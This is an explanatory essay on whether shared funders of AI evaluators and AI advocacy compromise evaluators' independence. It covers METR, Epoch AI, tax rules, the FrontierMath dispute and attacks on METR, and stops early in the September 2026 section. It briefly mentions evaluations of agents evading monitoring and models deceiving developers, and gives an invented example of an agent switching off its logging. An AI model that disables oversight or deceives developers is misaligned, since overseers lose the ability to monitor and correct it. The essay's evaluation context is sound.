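# Keeping AI evaluators credible when their funders also back advocacy

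## What makes an AI evaluator independent of its funders?

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI systems, or reviews AI companies' safety claims about them, and reports its findings. A third-party evaluator does not belong to the company whose system it tests. Several third-party evaluators are non-profits funded by donations, and some of their donors also pay for advocacy on AI, meaning work to change laws, policy or public opinion, including lobbying, campaigning and election spending. A donor who pays for both is a shared funder. A shared funder might make an evaluator's findings less accurate, or might only make people trust them less. To distinguish these two effects, we need to know what independence could mean for an organisation that has to get its money from someone.

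### What evaluators do, and who relies on them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose many authors include staff of several evaluators, distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, which can involve both, a qualified party systematically examines records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the result. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has mostly done evaluation. Its staff measure what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can do. More recently they have studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether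 anyone could detect and contain them.

AI companies use evaluators' findings, as do investors, insurers, customers and policymakers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its member firms using outside assessments to confirm, or build confidence in, their own safety claims. Legislators have also begun to give evaluators a role in law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American statutes. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large AI companies to undergo yearly third-party audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. A California law of September 2026 sets up a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check AI systems against set criteria, but does not require companies to hire one.

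Almost none of these users can repeat the tests. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that models write before answering, and told it how they monitor AI agents inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it called that judgement subjective. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Readers of the public report therefore rely on METR's word about material they will never see.

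That gap may widen. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to taking in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to the company. They should learn more than evaluators who work from outside, but the public will be no better able to check them.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing has the same difficulty, since shareholders cannot check a company's books themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires auditors to be independent of their clients both "in fact and in appearance". An AI evaluator is independent in fact if its work is free from influence, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would believe that it is. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) explains that appearance matters because investors who doubt an auditor's independence will have less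 confidence in the audit, however good it is. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a US government report, calls independence crucial to public trust in AI evaluation results.

The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* judges the appearance of independence from the viewpoint of a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts and circumstances. By that standard, a hostile post about an evaluator's donors proves little, because its author may know nothing about the grant terms. Evaluators must also do more than avoid breaking specific rules. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned auditors that avoiding the listed prohibitions is necessary but not sufficient.

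A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does, so having one does not mean that the evaluator has done anything wrong. Evaluators commonly manage such ties through recusal and firewalls. Recusal keeps people out of work in which they have a conflict. A firewall is a rule or structure that stops a funder from influencing the questions, methods, findings or publication.

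In an invented example, a non-profit evaluator called Hollin spends $10 million a year, $4 million of which comes from one donor, Margit Doyle. Doyle made her money as an early investor in an AI company, Norwell, and still holds shares in it. She also believes that advanced AI could escape human control, and she funds a campaign to make AI companies obtain a licence before they release their strongest models. She has never told Hollin what to find. A Hollin researcher who is married to a Norwell engineer would practise recusal by staying out of the Norwell tests. A grant agreement that bars Doyle from choosing tests, seeing drafts or delaying a report would be a firewall.

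### Three different ties

Public argument about "who funds the evaluators" often runs together three arrangements that give people reason to want different results.

Suppose first that Norwell pays Hollin to test its model. Both have reason to prefer lenient findings, because Norwell wants a clean report and Hollin wants the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations typically happen when an AI company opts in or when it commissions and pays for the work, and that paying for the work can create conflicts of interest. An evaluator that refuses the fee can still depend on AI companies in other ways. METR takes no money from them and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant amounts of free model access from them and needs them to agree to give it access. METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships affected the design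 of the 2026 pilot, including the option to leave silently.

Doyle's Norwell shares are a second kind of tie. A damaging report on Norwell could cost her money, even though Norwell pays Hollin nothing. This tie too gives her an incentive to be lenient towards Norwell, and it might also give her one to be harsh on Norwell's competitors.

Doyle's campaign, however, gives her a reason to welcome an alarming report. She earns nothing if the licensing law passes, but such a report would help it pass. A donor who campaigned against regulation would have a reason to welcome a reassuring report. Kalkar and colleagues list ideological commitments, along with financial relationships, among the things that should not determine which evidence evaluators consider, how they interpret it or what they report. Under their standard, evaluators can have opinions about AI as long as those opinions don't settle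 the findings in advance.

Some critics complain that Hollin's donor, Doyle, owns AI shares, and others that she bankrolls AI alarmism. These complaints allege opposite biases, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Doyle fits both, but there is no reason to expect the two incentives to cancel out, because they matter most in different situations. Her shares matter most when Hollin reports on a Norwell product, and her campaign matters most when Hollin publishes on industry-wide danger in the month of a vote. Any resulting bias could therefore change direction between reports, which would make it harder for readers to correct for than a constant one.

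Legislators have mostly focused on auditors' ties to AI companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Illinois law requires auditors to be "financially independent" of the leading AI companies, and an Ohio bill requires independence from the AI industry. Hollin might well meet both requirements. Brundage and colleagues go further, calling for auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence", which would cover the influence of a donor's cause. But most of the safeguards in their summary concern payment by the audited company and staff who move between industry and auditing.

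### How a donor could shape results without giving an order

Doyle could affect what the public learns from evaluators in at least five ways without giving them any instructions. Whether donors' money does shift findings is an empirical question.

Doyle begins by choosing whom to fund. Suppose five teams apply, two that think loss of control is likely and three that do not, and she funds the two. Both report their findings honestly, but the evidence that reaches the public now comes from people who shared her expectations before they ran any tests. A firewall inside Hollin cannot prevent this, because she made the choice before Hollin had the money. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, describe a small pool of evaluators who share social networks and schools of thought with AI company staff, and warn of an ideological "monoculture". They are worried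 about closeness to the companies, but a few like-minded donors could produce much the same result.

Funders also influence which questions an evaluator studies. Doyle's grant pays for tests of whether agents evade monitoring. Hollin's staff could equally have tested whether chatbots give wrong advice about welfare benefits, but nobody offered to pay for that. Legislators end up with much more evidence about one danger than the other, and may mistake the difference in evidence for a difference in risk. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that current laws and bills focus on catastrophic risk at the expense of more common harms, though they blame the AI companies' agenda more than any donor's. METR says that independent funding has been crucial to its ability to pursue the research directions it finds most promising. That is a real benefit, but it also confirms that an evaluator's choice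 of questions depends on what its funders will support.

Many results are then ambiguous and need interpretation. Suppose Hollin runs an agent through 40 trials, and in 6 of them the agent switches off the logging that records its actions. In 3 of those 6, the instructions could be read as permission to do so. The rate of misbehaviour is 15 per cent if Hollin counts all six and 7.5 per cent if it leaves out the doubtful ones. Competent people could defend either figure. Real evaluations also leave room for judgement. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists research notes on how modelling assumptions affect its "time horizon" results, which estimate how long a task, measured in skilled human working time, an AI system can complete. A donor's outlook can influence such judgements even if nobody cheats. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on forensic experts to support the claim that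 bias can unconsciously affect what people notice and which evidence they pursue.

Hollin also has choices about how to publish. It can lead with the agent that switched off its logs, or with the 34 trials in which the logging stayed on. It can release the report two days before a hearing on Doyle's licensing law or two months after, and can leave a reassuring companion study unpublished because it seems dull. It can do all of this without printing a false sentence. METR has been unusually frank about using this sort of discretion in its dealings with companies. It wrote that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. Those decisions seem reasonable, but METR said that its relationships with the companies had affected its judgement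 calls. An evaluator that depended on one donor would face the same kind of decisions, with the pressure coming from the donor instead.

The last source of pressure is the fear of losing the grant. Doyle's money runs out in December, and in October Hollin's director has to decide how prominently to report that a new model looks safer than the last one. The director knows what Doyle hopes to read and how many salaries depend on her, so he or she can feel pressure without hearing from Doyle. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for this work as unpredictable and insufficient, which would make the fear worse. However, the article argues for a different source of funding, and stressing philanthropy's weaknesses helps its case. METR's approach, described in *Why donate?*, is to rely on a wide range of independent donors.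 That should help with renewal, because a group can survive losing one donor in twenty. But if the twenty donors think alike, it does much less to change which groups and questions get funded.

### Why the legal line between charity and lobbying does not settle the matter

An evaluator's charitable status is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. An evaluator accused of serving a campaign might point to that status because American tax law separates charitable work from political work.

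Hollin would be a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors could generally deduct their gifts from taxable income. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), prepared by the US Congress's tax staff, such a charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities. The Political Law Briefing (2026) calls the test for "substantial" vague. Many charities can instead choose a formula that caps their lobbying at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the third $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. If all of Hollin's $10 million counts as such spending, it could spend $650,000 a year on lobbying and keep its status.

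Doyle's campaign would be part of a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation. Gifts to such a group are generally not tax-deductible. But the IRS lets it lobby as its primary activity and do some election work, as long as the election work is not primary.

Stricter rules apply if Doyle gives through a private foundation, a charity that typically has one funder or a few. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, a foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax of 20 per cent of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it can owe 5 per cent. The rule has wide openings, however:

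- The foundation can give Hollin a general grant that Hollin later uses in part for lobbying, so long as the foundation did not earmark the money for that, as the IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains.
- It can pay for a specific Hollin project that includes some lobbying, if its grants do not exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget, according to the IRS's *Specific project grants*.
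- It can even fund a group that is not a public charity, such as the campaign, if it supervises the spending and the grant agreement expressly forbids lobbying with the money. Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations* sets out that condition.

Doyle can also pay for the campaign without using the foundation. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a philanthropist can make charitable grants through a foundation and lobby through an affiliated 501(c)(4), as long as the two keep their affairs and assets separate. Alternatively, she can put everything into a limited liability company, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did. Such a company can make grants, lobby, and hold a stake of any size in a business, because the tax limits on foundations don't apply to it. Doyle can lawfully donate to Hollin, own shares in Norwell and pay for the campaign at the same time.

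Under the tax code, a charity is also not lobbying when it distributes nonpartisan analysis of a bill without advocating legislative action. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends this exception to non-profits as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses". Hollin can therefore send its findings to every legislator who will vote on the licensing law, and the campaign can then quote those findings.

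These rules govern what each organisation does with its money. They do not cover Doyle's reasons for choosing Hollin over the other applicants, or the director's worries in October. Hollin could spend nothing on lobbying and still depend for 40 per cent of its budget on someone who wants a particular bill to pass.

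## Who pays for AI evaluation, and who pays for AI advocacy?

AI companies run most of the tests that they cite when they release a model. The broadest count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, and traces every evaluation in them to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 from outsiders. The same outsiders appear in different developers' cards, and some of them get money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

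The researchers also tested whether funding was more concentrated than chance would produce. Some funders would appear several times even if evaluators picked them at random, but the actual concentration was significantly greater, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing repeatedly. This is a fairly weak test, because a random spread was unlikely when few donors care about AI evaluation and some are far richer than others. The result confirms that a few funders matter a great deal, but it doesn't show whether they changed any finding.

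The map includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. It also starts from system cards, but outsiders publish many evaluations elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined developer and third-party tests for problems such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental harm, and described the coverage as uneven. If a university team publishes such a test after a model's release, a count of system cards will miss both the test and its funder.

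### What the evaluators disclose

The field is small. Brundage and colleagues gave METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators. Evaluators differ a lot in how much they reveal about their income.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds tests such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, reveals the most about its funding. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with a date and a sum. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its listed gifts since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. All other gifts with a stated sum total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96 per cent of the combined amount. More than half of the other $2.2 million came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, or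 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he funds. These figures leave out donations under $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size and Epoch AI's income from contracts.

Those contracts include work for companies whose models Epoch AI tests. It has developed FrontierMath with OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch AI therefore has versions of all three ties in the invented Hollin case: work for AI companies, a financial interest in the industry, and a dominant donor that also backs policy work. It says it does not lobby or recommend policies.

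METR discloses less. Its tax filing for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. Contributions made up 99.7 per cent of the revenue, and none came from selling services. The largest award whose amount is public came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the think tank RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, about twice what it spent in 2024.

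METR names many other supporters without giving sums. They include The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR has also received money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, and on the SFF's recommendation. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures do not appear on the list, but it ends with "many others", so their absence does not rule out a gift.

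METR has also tightened its rule on donations from AI company staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, within limits. For example, it excluded senior decision-makers, and such gifts had to make up less than half of its funding. By late 2026 METR could no longer accept any donation made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Under the old rule, less senior staff could together have supplied almost half of METR's money.

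The companies still give METR free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of a model. In 2025, Barnes mentioned free access as an example of METR's "conflicting incentives". METR does not publish a value for the tokens, but it should be able to estimate one, as MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, has done. MATS's *Financial Transparency* values free access from OpenAI at $120,000 in 2026 and an award from Google at $100,000 in 2025. METR's use may be much larger or smaller, and a published figure would let readers judge how much METR would lose by falling out with a company.

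Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has moved away from donations. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave it start-up funding (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*). In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, but Apollo Research did not say how much it raised. A separate product team is building tools to monitor AI agents and is first seeking customers at the frontier of developing or using them. Philanthropy still pays for some of the governance work and research. Apollo Research also takes part directly in policy debates. In September 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate and proposed four steps for it to take.

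FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also runs evaluations, combines donors' money with industry's. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as the main sources of its 2025 commitments, but does not give the amount each promised. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports the AI Safety Fund. Founders Pledge, another philanthropic donor, paid for manipulation tests that FAR.AI is developing for use by a regulator, the European AI Office.

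Redwood Research investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

### What else the donors pay for

Coefficient Giving's staff look for promising grants and recommend them to donors. The main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune accounts for most of the $7 billion behind Coefficient Giving, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, across all its causes, and more than doubled the amount from donors other than Good Ventures.

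This arrangement makes the money hard to trace. MATS received about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025, but only $4.6 million came directly from Good Ventures. The rest came through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, two charities that hold and pay out other people's donations. Someone who searched only Good Ventures' grants would have missed more than three-quarters of the money.

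Coefficient Giving is a very large funder of AI safety, particularly evaluation. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay, estimates that it has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding. In 2024, its recorded grants for technical safety work totalled $28 million, of which 68 per cent, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki, an online database that compiles other people's records.

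In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy said it wanted more of this work because some AI companies have made "if-then commitments" that depend on accurate evaluations. These are promises to take steps such as pausing training if a model passes a danger threshold. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for evaluations partly because it favoured policies that need them. That gives it a stake in evaluators existing, and perhaps in their having influence. This motive is weaker evidence that it wants alarming results, since a false alarm would trigger the commitments for no reason and make companies less willing to keep them.

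The clearest record of policy funding is for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It names Open Philanthropy and the SFF among its funders, according to Longterm Wiki, and says that its own team has editorial control. Both donors also support evaluators, so they count as shared funders. Other grants are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a $5.16 million grant in November 2022 to a group that does technical research and builds up the field. The grant was for general support, so the group could choose how to use it, and the sum cannot simply count as advocacy money.

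Tallinn's grants have a similar range. In July 2023 the SFF gave $189,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists $548,000 of Tallinn's money for METR in the SFF's 2025 round. Of this, $428,000 was matching funding, which a donor pledges based on what others give. METR confirms in its own list that the SFF recommended gifts to it, but does not confirm the amount. If METR received the full $548,000, the grant equalled about 7 per cent of its 2024 spending.

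Longview Philanthropy is harder to classify because it both advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds, one of which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. METR does not say which Longview fund supported it or how much it received. METR would depend little on any one of thousands of small donors, but it might depend heavily on a billionaire whose gift Longview arranged.

### The donors' shares in Anthropic

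Two of these donors invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies that METR and others evaluate. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors and sat in on board meetings as a non-voting observer. The newspaper expected his stake to be worth billions when Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Tallinn among the company's early investors.

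Longterm Wiki estimates Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent, and reports that he and Tuna moved $500 million of it into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. The upper estimate is about three times the lower one, so the range is not much use for working out how much he has to lose.

It is also unclear what Moskovitz wants evaluators to find. He has said publicly that he worries Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too fast for society to control. He has conflicting incentives, as does Margit Doyle, the donor Hollin invented.

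### Does METR depend on Anthropic's success?

In a September 2026 post on X, Bass (2026) alleged that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". According to this argument, Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, which make up most of its portfolio, and is the main funder of a network of organisations that includes METR's backers. Bass concludes that if Anthropic failed, METR's backers would fail too, so METR cannot risk harming Anthropic.

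The first step has some support, since Moskovitz invested and part of his stake seems to have moved to a non-profit. The $7.7 billion figure and the claim about the portfolio need checking against the foundation's tax filings.

The link from Good Ventures to METR is much weaker. The closest grants went to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an evaluation team before becoming independent in December 2023. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to the center, one for $265,000 and one for $1.25 million. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* dates the larger one to November 2022 and describes it as general support over two years. Some of that money may have paid for METR's early work, but the amount was modest, and METR has since raised far more elsewhere.

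Money could also have reached METR through intermediaries. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) describes the work without naming the donors who paid for it, and Longview's pooled funds have many contributors. Good Ventures might have supplied some of this money, though there is no public evidence that it did. METR could settle most of the question by publishing the sums it received and asking its intermediaries to name their largest donors.

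Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was once an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Fortune (2025) covered his move to a job at Anthropic. This personal connection could matter for other reasons, but it is not a source of income for METR and does not show that METR would run short of money if Anthropic's shares fell.

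The "payroll" claim is wrong as stated, since METR takes no money from AI companies, and nobody has documented the weaker claim that it depends on Good Ventures. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is a documented METR donor, but his known grant is too small to support the claim that METR needs his money to survive. Bass's argument would be stronger against Epoch AI or Redwood Research, which do rely on Coefficient Giving. Even there, it would establish a conflict of interest without showing whether any report was wrong.

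Bass also alleges that METR's funders pay for the Tarbell Center, which places articles about AI risk in well-known publications. Such funding would be ordinary for these donors, but his post gives no specific grant, date or sum.

### Political money from the AI industry

People who want lighter regulation have spent heavily too. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections and must disclose its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a technology venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. Those three gifts total more than all the funding Epoch AI lists from Coefficient Giving since 2022. By mid-2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates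 had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertising.

Whether OpenAI itself has paid is disputed. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that Leading the Future funds, and he told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding him. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company has given anything. The Brockmans' donation is on record, and OpenAI describes it as personal.

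Anthropic has paid for advocacy on the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards, on the condition that the group not use the money to influence federal elections. Transformer calculates in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million from other, undisclosed donors to super PACs. Six people, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, also gave to those super PACs under their own names. Nobody outside Public First Action can check whether its undisclosed donors also fund evaluators.

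Neither METR nor Epoch AI lists Andreessen or Horowitz as a donor. The documented overlap between philanthropic funding for evaluation and for policy work is therefore mostly on the side that worries about catastrophic risk. This leaves out the 68 per cent of evaluations that companies do themselves. Anthropic, for example, pays the staff who test its models and also funds a campaign about how the law should treat such models. An outside evaluator that shares a funder with an advocacy group is at least a separate organisation, with its own managers and reputation to lose.

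### The wealth from Anthropic's stock market listing

The sums above may soon be small compared with new donations. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is about a hundred times what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Many employees will probably donate too, although most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027.

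Anthropic is setting up its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholders' approval, and allows the board to add 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. The fund may make large donations to non-profits. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. This should keep that money away from campaigns, but it would not stop an evaluator from becoming dependent on a company it tests.

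METR's rules appear to exclude gifts from the fund and from Anthropic's staff, but they are less clear about pooled money. If an Anthropic engineer gave $5 million to a pooled fund, and its managers sent some of it to METR without consulting her, the published wording would not clearly forbid it, because she did not make or direct the donation to METR. The same could happen on a much larger scale at Coefficient Giving, which Semafor calls a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Epoch AI, Redwood Research and FAR.AI all take grants from Coefficient Giving, so they could come to get most of their funding from Anthropic shares without accepting a donation from anyone who works at Anthropic.

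## Have funding disputes cost AI evaluators credibility?

Critics attacked these donors' influence well before Anthropic's listing made some of the donors much richer. In the best-known early attack, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) described how Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists across the American government. His article was more about advocacy than evaluation, but later critics of evaluators have made much the same argument.

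### Politico, RAND and the letter to NIST

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. By October 2023 three of the senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

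The critics Bordelon quoted feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. They also suspected that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

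Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that strict rules would cost the biggest companies most. Horizon's director said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, in a 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also wrote that it valued ideological diversity.

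RAND's work is closer to AI evaluation, because it has studied whether AI models could help people plan biological attacks. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a licensing proposal to a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the draft was not final, that the donations did not affect its recommendations and that its rules stop funders from influencing its analysis. The timing looks bad but is weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind, since Open Philanthropy may have chosen researchers who already shared its worries.

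In December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. According to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), NIST had told committee staff that it planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. The members objected to this plan and complained that outside research on AI safety was often secretive and short of evidence. Two unnamed people said that RAND was one of the intended recipients and that its ties to Open Philanthropy worried the committee. The letter did not name the recipients, but a footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without proper scientific peer review. RAND replied that the report had been peer reviewed.

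NIST said that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. Five days after the letter, it asked the public for advice on standards for testing AI models, though it was unclear whether the letter had prompted this, according to a Wired story republished by AIPressRoom. The legislators may therefore have changed how NIST awarded money. But their written complaints were about procedure and scientific method, and only anonymous sources mentioned the donor.

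There is no public record of RAND losing a grant over the dispute about its funding. In February 2024 NIST admitted RAND and METR to a consortium of more than 200 organisations that would help the new AI Safety Institute. Membership brought no funding, so it shows only that NIST had not excluded them. By then, RAND had published an experiment in which teams using a language model planned biological attacks that were no more viable than those planned by teams with only the internet. That result counts against the view that Open Philanthropy's funding leads to alarming findings.

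The Horizon story lasted longer. After Donald Trump returned to office, the Washington Examiner revived it in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's undisclosed funding

The FrontierMath dispute of January 2025 was about an AI company's funding of an evaluator and the late disclosure of that funding. It did not involve a shared funder. The evaluator admitted that it had done something wrong.

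In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of new mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. The best models then solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems private, because a model that has seen a problem and its answer during training can score well without being able to do the mathematics. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark in a new version of its paper, whose earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

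In January a contractor for Epoch AI wrote on the web forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a "holdout" set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

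OpenAI could have kept that promise and still used the problems to choose between versions of a model, or to decide how long the model should work on each question. Either could raise the score. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either, but its competitors did not have the problems and so could not have done the same. Readers comparing o3 with other models in December had no way of knowing about this difference in access.

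Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about OpenAI's involvement. Its contract had barred it from revealing that involvement until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access when they signed up. It also settled on a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. A much worse score on those 50 than on the rest would suggest that OpenAI's access had helped its model.

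Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 when OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, so the gap between this score and OpenAI's 25 per cent does not show that OpenAI cheated. Still, Epoch AI had published an unflattering result about the company that paid for the benchmark.

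Epoch AI lost some trust over the affair. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known. Six people contacted by one critic are a small sample, but they had direct knowledge and said the secrecy mattered to them. None of the later disputes has produced as much evidence of lost trust. Commercial damage is harder to find, since Epoch AI still works for AI companies and has kept its largest donor.

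### The attacks on METR in September 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaire backers. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). A year later evaluators became targets too, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give employee-like access to evaluators "such as METR". He compared the idea to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

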